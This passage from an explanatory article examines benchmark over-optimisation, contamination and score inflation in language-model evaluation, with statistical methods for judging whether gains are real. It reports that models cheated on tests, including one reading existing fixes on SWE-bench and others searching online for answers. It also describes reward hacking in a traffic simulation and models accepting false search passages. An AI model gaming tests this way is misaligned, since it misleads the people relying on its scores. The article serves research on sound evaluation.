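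| Tuning program | The 12 tuned tasks | All 22 tasks, before more tuning | All 22 tasks, after more tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA, which rewrites prompts, improved the agent on the tasks used for tuning, but the tuned agent did slightly worse than the untuned one on the larger set. If target quality means success on the larger set, this looks like over-optimisation, but the gap of 2.3 points is one success in 44 attempts. On the ten new tasks alone, the figures imply that the GEPA agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and the untuned agent in 10, a difference that could still easily be chance.

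The prompt is better evidence. It grew from 5 lines to 103 during the first round of tuning, and much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks, which can do little to help with other kinds of task. The favourable result for RELAI-VCL warrants more caution because RELAI-VCL is the researchers' own product. It rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this also filters out narrow tricks, but the experiment is too small to confirm that.

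### Why the old image tests held up

Researchers competed on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 for years with the test images freely available, so these benchmarks should have been among the worst affected by reuse. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues published new test sets that followed the original procedures as closely as possible, and reran existing models on them. Accuracy generally fell. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports a drop of between 4% and 15% on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, according to Mania and colleagues' summary of the results.

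The fall seems more likely to have happened because the new images were slightly harder for every model than because of repeated testing. Repeated testing should have made the newest models lose the most ground, since their developers had the most time to adapt to the old test, but those models kept their lead. Competitions on the website Kaggle produced similar results. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings on the public test questions predicted rankings on hidden ones remarkably well, even though thousands of teams could enter the same competition.

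Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he argues that they drove progress because their rankings of methods carried over to other data, even though the scores didn't. Researchers mainly needed to know which method was better, and a ranking can show that even if all the scores are too high. In a particularly demanding test, researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that they had made as different from ImageNet as possible. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

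The similarity between models explains part of this stability. Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed another explanation, that researchers mostly take notice when a new model clearly beats the record. If they ignore all other scores, they get little information from the test. The number of questions needed for a reliable record then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi proved that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many separate scores, because a submission can then set a record under one weighting of the scores without improving under other weightings. In the worst case, the number of questions needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require ten times as many questions, compared with twice as many under logarithmic growth.

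A larger obstacle to applying the ImageNet result to language models is that they train on different and mostly undisclosed collections of web text, whereas ImageNet models usually trained on the same data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts that benchmarks rank models reliably when the models share training data. Hardt compares ranking models with different training data to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed, and suggests preparing models equally before comparing them. The image results are therefore good evidence that choosing models by their scores on one test does limited harm to rankings, but weak evidence about tests whose questions some models have already seen.

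### The first refreshed fact tests

RealTime QA (2023) took new questions from quizzes on news websites, about ten per release. FreshQA (2024) kept a fixed set of 600 questions and updated the answers as the facts changed. Both depended on people to do the updating, and RealTime QA stopped in January 2024.

Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) showed in *UnSeenTimeQA* that once the updates stop, a model with a later knowledge cutoff can score much higher. They tested two versions of GPT-4, with cutoffs in September 2021 and December 2023, on 150 questions each from RealTime QA, FreshQA and the set that Zhao and colleagues built from Wikipedia tables, using the answers as of 2023. Without any documents to consult, the newer version scored between 2 and 2.8 times as high as the older one.

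Uddin and colleagues call this contamination, but whether it spoils the test depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the aim is to check whether a model gives current answers, a model that learned the facts of 2023 from ordinary news has done what it should. The score is misleading only if it is meant to measure something else, such as the ability to search or to reason about dates.

### LiveNewsBench

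*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests how well models search the web, using questions meant to be impossible to answer from memory. The system takes events from Wikipedia's archive of current events. For each event, it searches about 100 news outlets for articles published between three days before and eleven days after, and keeps an average of 5.3. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires facts from more than one of the articles.

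The system gives the question and the articles back to GPT-5.1 and keeps the question only if the model reaches the same answer again. GPT-5.1 also checks the question against the rules for a good question. A person then reviewed questions that had passed these automatic checks, rejecting about 15%, until 200 were accepted. A second reviewer independently looked at 100 of them and agreed with the first on 92%.

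The December 2025 edition has 340 test questions about events in November and December, including the 200 reviewed ones. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the test questions every three months. An edition costs only about $700, which includes more than 600 training questions about older events.

They asked the questions once without internet access and once with up to five searches and five page visits, to separate memory from search. They also ran FreshQA without internet access for comparison.

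| Model | FreshQA, no search | LiveNewsBench, no search | LiveNewsBench, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8% | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 10.0% | 84.5% |

A model can evidently score high on FreshQA without search. Of the models in the table, DeepSeek scored lowest without search on both tests, but highest with it. Across all the models tested, LiveNewsBench scores ranged from 3.5% to 21.5% without search and from 11% to 90% with it.

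Models answered some questions correctly without search by making educated guesses. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers. Several models named the CIA, probably because of its long history of covert operations abroad. A score of 21.5% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the questions had leaked.

The scores with search depend on more than the model's ability to search. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to request a search or page in the correct format on 44% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with Zhang and colleagues' software but 40% with Anthropic's search service, while GPT-5.2 scored 74% with their software and 90% with OpenAI's service. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% with three searches allowed, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven. Allowing more searches shouldn't make a model worse and then better, so a gap of several points between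 two models may mean little.

LiveNewsBench is less useful for testing whether a model is up to date on changing facts, because its rules exclude questions whose answers may change. Its questions are about what happened in particular events, so the answers should still be correct years later. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension for answers that change as events unfold.

### FutureBench

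Search can also return a false page, and *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested how models respond to one. It used 3,629 questions from TiEBe, an existing collection of questions about dated news events. About half concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of the models tested on these questions. The rest concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

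Each model first answered every question without supporting text, or declined if it had no answer. This showed which facts it already had. Lai and Huang then gave it one of three short passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. One supported the correct answer, one supported a false answer, and one left the question open. For example, the false passage for a question about Joe Biden's choice of health secretary in December 2020 named Julian Castro instead of Xavier Becerra.

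The table shows how often each model was right without a passage, and how often it repeated the false answer when given the false passage. The models were instructed to use both the passage and their own knowledge. The second column is calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Right without a passage, older events | Newer events | Repeated the false answer, older events | Newer events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
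| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 4.6% | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.8% | 4.8% | 82.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.5% | 1.8% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 1.3% | 79.9% | 93.4% |

All five models were more easily misled about events their training hadn't covered. Users often search for such news, so a test made up of older questions would badly overstate GPT-5.1's resistance to false pages. However, the passages had no named source and the models had nothing else to compare them with, so accepting them was often reasonable.

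A prompt change can also help on newer questions but hurt on older ones. Lai and Huang tried instructions to check the passage first and then treat it as the main source. With Llama 4 Maverick, this raised the share of false answers from 80.8% to 86.8% on older events but lowered it from 88.8% to 76.9% on newer ones. Whether a developer keeps the change could therefore depend on which events they use to tune the prompt.

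On newer events, Llama stopped repeating false answers mostly by declining to answer. It also declined when the passages were true, and its accuracy on those fell from 82.0% to 62.5%. The share of false answers on its own is therefore another proxy, because a model can lower it by refusing to answer.

### Invented events

In UnSeenTimeQA, Uddin and colleagues avoid leaked facts by asking about events that never happened. Its stories describe trucks and planes moving packages between places with names such as "l1_0". Some questions ask where a package is at 10:53 PM, and others ask where it is two hours after a stated time or where it would be if a journey took 66 minutes longer. A program works out the answers by tracking each package, and it can generate new stories as needed.

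The difficulty depends on how much timing information the story includes. Easy stories give the start and end of each event, medium ones give the start and duration, and hard ones give only durations. In the hardest stories, events can also overlap, as when workers load two packages at once. GPT-4o got 93.7% of the easy questions right and 92.9% of the medium ones, but only 49.8% of the hard ones and 42.9% of the hardest. In a small comparison with 15 questions per level, three people averaged 84% on the hardest.

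In a sample of 60 of its errors, GPT-4o most often left out an event when a hard story had no overlapping events. When events overlapped, it most often treated them as if they happened one after another. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do far better.

Because the story contains everything needed for the answer, memorised facts don't help and the answer key can't go out of date. But following a package through a story doesn't show whether a model knows any facts, such as the name of Japan's current prime minister. Inventing the events also doesn't prevent training on similar material. The program that writes the stories is public and uses fixed templates, so a developer could generate a million practice questions in the same style.

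### What new questions leave unrepaired

New questions about recent events deal with the problems they were designed for, because their answers start out current and a model can't have memorised news from after its cutoff. But the answer to a question about a recent event can still be an old fact. An April 2026 entry in FutureBench asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date it had announced years before. Testing each model without a passage identifies many of these questions, but sorting them by event date does not.

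Fresh questions don't correct a grader's errors. LiveNewsBench grades answers using GPT-4.1 and the grading instructions from SimpleQA, so if that combination tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, it will do so in every edition. FutureBench uses Gemini 3 Flash both to write the passages and to grade the responses. GPT-5.1 agreed with its grades on 92% of a sample of 200, but no person checked them, and two language models can make the same mistake.

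Automatic question writing adds errors. If GPT-5.1 misreads an article when writing a question, it may misread it the same way when checking the question. Zhang and colleagues argue that the unreviewed questions are good enough because six models ranked in the same order on all 340 questions as on the 200 reviewed ones. But those 200 make up most of the 340, so the two rankings aren't independent. On the reviewed questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5%, behind GPT-5.2 at 74.0% and GPT-4.1 at 72.5%. If the models' results on those questions were the same in the full test, Gemini got about 73% of the other 140 right, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 69% and GPT-4.1 at 64%. Chance may explain much of the difference, but the matching rankings don't show that human review is unnecessary.

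New editions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a developer picks the version that scores highest out of 100 on one edition, and its score falls from 54% there to 50% on the next. The first score may have been partly luck, the new questions may be harder, or both. Lai and Huang recommend running a fixed set of questions alongside each new set and reporting the two results separately. The fixed set shows how models change on identical questions, but it gradually becomes a test of older facts as the models' knowledge cutoffs move forward.

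Small editions bring back selection inflation. A RealTime QA release has ten questions, so the standard error at 50% accuracy is 16 points. LiveNewsBench's 200 reviewed questions reduce it to 3.5 points, but the best of 100 independent versions of a model still scores about 9 points too high. Fresh questions remove this inflation only if the developer chooses a version before seeing how the versions score on them.

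New questions also do not protect against training on similar ones. LiveNewsBench moves older events into a public training set for developers to use in reinforcement learning. This may well teach models to search better, but it could also teach them what GPT-5.1's questions tend to look like. Either would raise their scores on a new edition written by the same system. A developer would need questions of a different kind, as in IFBench, to distinguish better searching from familiarity with the questions.

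Questions can also leak when a test allows web search. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or pages that republish parts of it, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. This can happen even if the model's training data is clean. Similarly, a coding model, IQuest-Coder, took SWE-bench with the complete history of each program on the test machine. It read the existing fixes in that history and beat much larger models.

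Such behaviour is common. According to Notes from the Circus, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and some had searched the internet for solutions. LiveNewsBench publishes its questions and answers, so models can find the answers online during the three months before the next edition replaces them. Blocking the pages that host the dataset would help, but models could still find copies elsewhere. Since the test requires models to search the web, a score alone can't show whether a model found the answers in news coverage or in the published dataset.

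## When does a benchmark score still tell us something?

Adding new questions, keeping answer keys current and penalising errors each fix one weakness of a benchmark but leave others. In theory, some proxies are safe to tune against without limit, but almost none of them are useful.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy score can never lower the target quality. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more counted room, which offsets the point lost if the kitchen is left dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because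 cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values it less.

A proxy that can't be hacked when a system acts predictably may become hackable when it acts at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The second robot scores lower on the two-room proxy, 0.9 against 1, but is worth more to the owner, 1.9 against 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can act at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every possible behaviour exactly as the target does, or gives them all the same score. Considering only behaviours that score close to the maximum doesn't help. Language models choose their words at random according to probabilities, so a benchmark that leaves anything out will fail this condition.

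The condition is too strict for practice because a proxy fails it if any bad trade exists, even one that tuning would never make. Skalse and colleagues concede this. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would get a low dishwashing score, but no dishwashing robot would discover that option during training. They also point out that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. If a developer only chooses from a fixed list of finished models, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist, though the developer's benchmark may not be one of them.

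### Guarantees near the original model

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy and the quality correlate across the untuned system's behaviour, and they count reward hacking only when quality ends up below its starting point. In one of their simulations, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive normally. A system trained to raise average speed made self-driving cars block the slip roads, which kept the motorway moving while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

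Write r for the correlation, P for the rise in the proxy score and Q for the rise in quality, with both rises in standard deviations of the untuned system's results. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

Q ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the tuned system has moved from the original. It resembles KL divergence but grows much faster when a very rare answer becomes more common. In the earlier example, where training makes a greatly overrated answer a million times as likely, the KL divergence is only 0.014, but χ² is about 1,000.

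For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the following, in standard deviations:

| Answers drawn | Rise in proxy | Guaranteed rise in quality | Expected rise if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | none | 2.26 |

The guarantee is strongest at around ten draws and ends before 60. Quality may well keep rising after that, as it does in the last column, but the correlation alone no longer rules out a fall.

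To use the formula, a developer has to estimate r by checking a sample of the untuned model's answers with an independent method. For time-sensitive questions, r also goes out of date, because an answer key that correlated well with the truth last year may correlate less well now.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on KL and χ² divergence, using a large reward model to stand in for true quality, as Gao and colleagues did. The untuned language model scored 16.37. Tuning without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, but the gains were small and the difference between them was within the variation from run to run. These results come from the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer can identify only by measuring quality independently.

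*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if you know how far the proxy can differ from the target, you can stop tuning early enough to prevent a fall in quality, though you may give up some real improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' work by training a system to maximise a pessimistic estimate of its true gain.

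### What is the score for?

When there is no guarantee that a benchmark score reflects quality, how useful the score is depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. A company might use a score to claim that its model answers 70% of questions correctly, that it beats a rival's model, or that this month's version improves on last month's.

The claim that a model answers 70% of people's questions correctly depends most on the quality of the benchmark. The benchmark's questions have to resemble those people ask, and every error in the answer key or the grading matters. Even a consistent error, such as a marker adding five points to every answer, would make the claim false.

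A benchmark can still rank models correctly when its errors affect all of them about equally. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of artificial library records, ranked models in much the same order as two collections of real texts did, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 in an early comparison. According to the paper, the order can be useful even if the scores themselves don't carry over.

Tuning can raise a model's score without making it more accurate, even when the questions and grader stay the same, because the grader may accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after tuning, and the grader accepts every right answer. If the grader also accepts 5% of wrong answers before tuning and 20% afterwards, perhaps because the wrong answers now sound more confident, the score rises from 52.5% to 60%. A grader could therefore rank unrelated models fairly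 well and still be a poor guide to whether tuning has helped.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for it in papers that introduce language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini and then reviewers removed articles that didn't fit, and 29 experts assessed the remaining 445.

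Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 17.1% chose any of their questions at random from a defined set, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others would often struggle to tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

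Convenient data can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, has a similar problem. It includes 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, and a model could do better on them without knowing more about anything else.

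Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define what they are measuring, keep other skills out of the score, choose representative questions and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for leaks, using statistics to compare models, analysing the errors models make and justifying the claim that the benchmark measures something important.

They applied these to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school maths, although leaked questions have probably helped raise scores over time. Using it as evidence of general logical reasoning would need more support.

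The review probably missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and two reviewers agreed only moderately when they assessed the same article. It also judged benchmarks mostly by what the articles reported, but a benchmark can be sound even if its creators never argued that it was. The checklist has no item for checking whether the answers to time-sensitive questions are still correct on the day of scoring.

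### Giving every model the same preparation

A fair ranking requires that no model has been trained for the test much more than the others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when training is unequal in this way in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of a test during training, for example by including questions of the same type, though not necessarily the test's own. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes scores hard to compare.

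Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models that had not received chat training. For the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a maths test. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and neither lead remained statistically significant.

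To check that practice could create such a lead, they gave the material to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by a similar amount. When both groups received more practice, the difference disappeared.

The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come mainly from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more facts. It disappeared when the researchers removed the list of four options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Preparing the models equally also changed their ranking, moving them by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by as many as 21.

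Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks went from agreeing on 76% of pairs to 88%, on average. For NQ-Open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

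Some of this agreement may reflect large models outscoring small ones, since the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After preparation, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, and that factor increased with training compute. The scores may therefore be less useful for choosing between two models of similar size than the average suggests.

Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential after adaptation, not its accuracy as released. That measure is useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the model, but anyone using the model as released needs the ordinary score. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

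For time-sensitive questions, equal preparation could erase the difference the test is meant to measure. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, training on Natural Questions moved Llama 2's answers towards 2017. A model that names current office-holders might go back to naming old ones after such preparation and lose its advantage. To avoid this, the practice questions would need answers that are current or don't change.

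Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% depending on which data they used to prepare it. Their alternative needs no training set. It trains the model on one example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, where it rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

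On maths tests, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model led the original by 27 points on average, but this lead almost vanished once all the models, including the original, had received the same training. One version, which had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Reinforcing a model's most common answer seems risky for facts, though, because that answer may be out of date. If the model usually named a former prime minister as the current one, the training would reinforce the mistake.

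Even well-prepared models can change rank when the grading software changes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity tests in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The two rankings of the same ten models were only weakly correlated (tau = 0.29), and some models moved by as many as five places. The tests used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may explain much of the disagreement, although the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

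### Conditions for time-sensitive questions

The conditions below draw on the failures in earlier sections. For a ranking, each condition has to hold for every model in it.

| Condition | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is correct on the scoring date | Compare each answer with a dated source just before scoring | Models lose points for answers that a current source supports |
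| Errors and abstentions count separately | Report right, wrong and declined as shares of all questions | Accuracy on attempted questions rises while the number of right answers falls |
| Developers reuse the test only a little | Record every version scored, and look for leaked questions | The best version loses its lead on unused questions |
| Access to search is known | Run the test with search on and off, and record the pages opened | The gain vanishes without search, or the model has opened a copy of the test |
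| The grader is sound | Have people mark a sample of accepted and rejected answers from before and after tuning | The grader's error rate changes with tuning |
| A second measure never guides tuning | Keep separate questions unused until the developer has chosen a version | The benchmark score rises but the second measure doesn't |

The condition on reuse is the hardest for outsiders to check. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public statistics on how much of the test was in their training data. Outsiders can't measure the overlap themselves because they don't have the training data.

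Developers can't rely on a search for exact copies of test questions. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), information about a test can also reach a model through near-duplicates, material from the same source, or repeated scoring on the same questions. A record of every version scored covers only the repeated scoring.

### A worked verdict

Suppose that tuning raises a model's benchmark score from 60% to 70%. The developer also has 500 fresh questions, each with a date, that played no part in tuning. On these, the model goes from 52% to 53%, or from 260 right answers to 265. (The figures are invented.)

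If the two versions had answered separate samples of 500 questions, the standard error of the change would be

√(0.52 × 0.48/500 + 0.53 × 0.47/500) = 3.2 points

A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the result, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7. A gain of 10 points falls outside that range. If the model had improved that much, a result this low would occur only about once in 450 attempts. At least 3 of the benchmark's 10 points therefore probably don't carry over to the fresh questions. The range also includes a modest loss, so the result doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

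The benchmark score was 8 points above the fresh score before tuning and 17 points above it afterwards. Wahi recommends reporting how much this gap has changed as well as its size, because part of it may have existed before tuning. Here the first 8 points could mean that the fresh questions are harder, but the other 9 appeared during tuning.

### Comparing the same questions

The developer can do better by giving both versions the same 500 questions and comparing the results one by one. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Write b for the number of questions the model gained and c for the number it lost. The standard error of the change, as a share of n questions, is

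√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In this example b − c is always 5, but the precision depends on how many results changed. The last two columns are in points.

| Same result before and after | Gained | Lost | Standard error | 95% range for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as if the two versions were unrelated | 127 | 122 | 3.2 | −5.2 to 7.2 |
| 85% | 40 | 35 | 1.7 | −2.4 to 4.4 |
| 95% | 15 | 10 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |

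Two versions of one model should usually agree on far more than half the questions, since even independently built image classifiers agreed on 85%. If the two versions agree on 95%, a real gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely, as is a loss of more than 1. At least 7 of the 10 points gained on the benchmark are then probably score inflation.

The comparison is still too imprecise to distinguish a one-point gain from no gain. To detect a true one-point gain four times out of five, the developer would need about 3,900 questions at 95% agreement, or about 39,000 if the versions were unrelated. These calculations also assume that each question provides independent evidence. If the 500 questions covered only 50 elections, with ten questions about each, the uncertainty would probably be larger than calculated.

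The list of changed results also shows which kinds of question the model gained and lost. If most of the 10 lost questions are about offices that recently changed hands, and the 15 gained ones are about settled history, tuning may have made the model answer as if it were an earlier date. That would make it less useful for following the news, even though its total score rose.

The tuning probably achieved little on questions like these, despite the higher benchmark score. If it made the model cheaper or easier to use without increasing wrong answers, the developer might still release the new version, but shouldn't advertise a 10-point improvement in accuracy. The fresh questions don't show why the gain didn't carry over. The model may have seen leaked questions, learned outdated answers or become more familiar with the format. Giving the old and new versions the same preparation, as Wang and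 Heckel did, would help test the last explanation.

### When the second measure guides tuning too

The fresh questions were informative because nobody had used them to choose which changes to keep. Suppose the developer now keeps a change only if it raises the fresh score by at least a point, and tries ten changes that have no real effect. With 85% agreement between versions, each change has about a 32% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%.

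The developer can then start from the lucky version and try ten more. The fresh score will tend to rise gradually while true accuracy stays the same, leaving the developer with two inflated scores that appear to confirm each other. Averaging the benchmark and the fresh questions into one target doesn't avoid this, because the average is a new proxy.

A developer can still use the fresh questions to check tuning, but each use makes them less independent. The safest approach is to choose the final version first, score it once on the fresh questions, and report the result whatever it is. The questions can then join the tuning set, and the next test will need new ones. A score will stay useful for longer if the developer looks at it a few times a year, and uses it only to stop harmful releases, than if an automated program consults it after every change.

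The second measure should also differ from the benchmark in more than its date. If the same language model grades both, errors it consistently misses can inflate both scores. Having people check a few hundred answers against dated sources is slower, but they are less likely to make the mistakes that the tuned model has learned to exploit.
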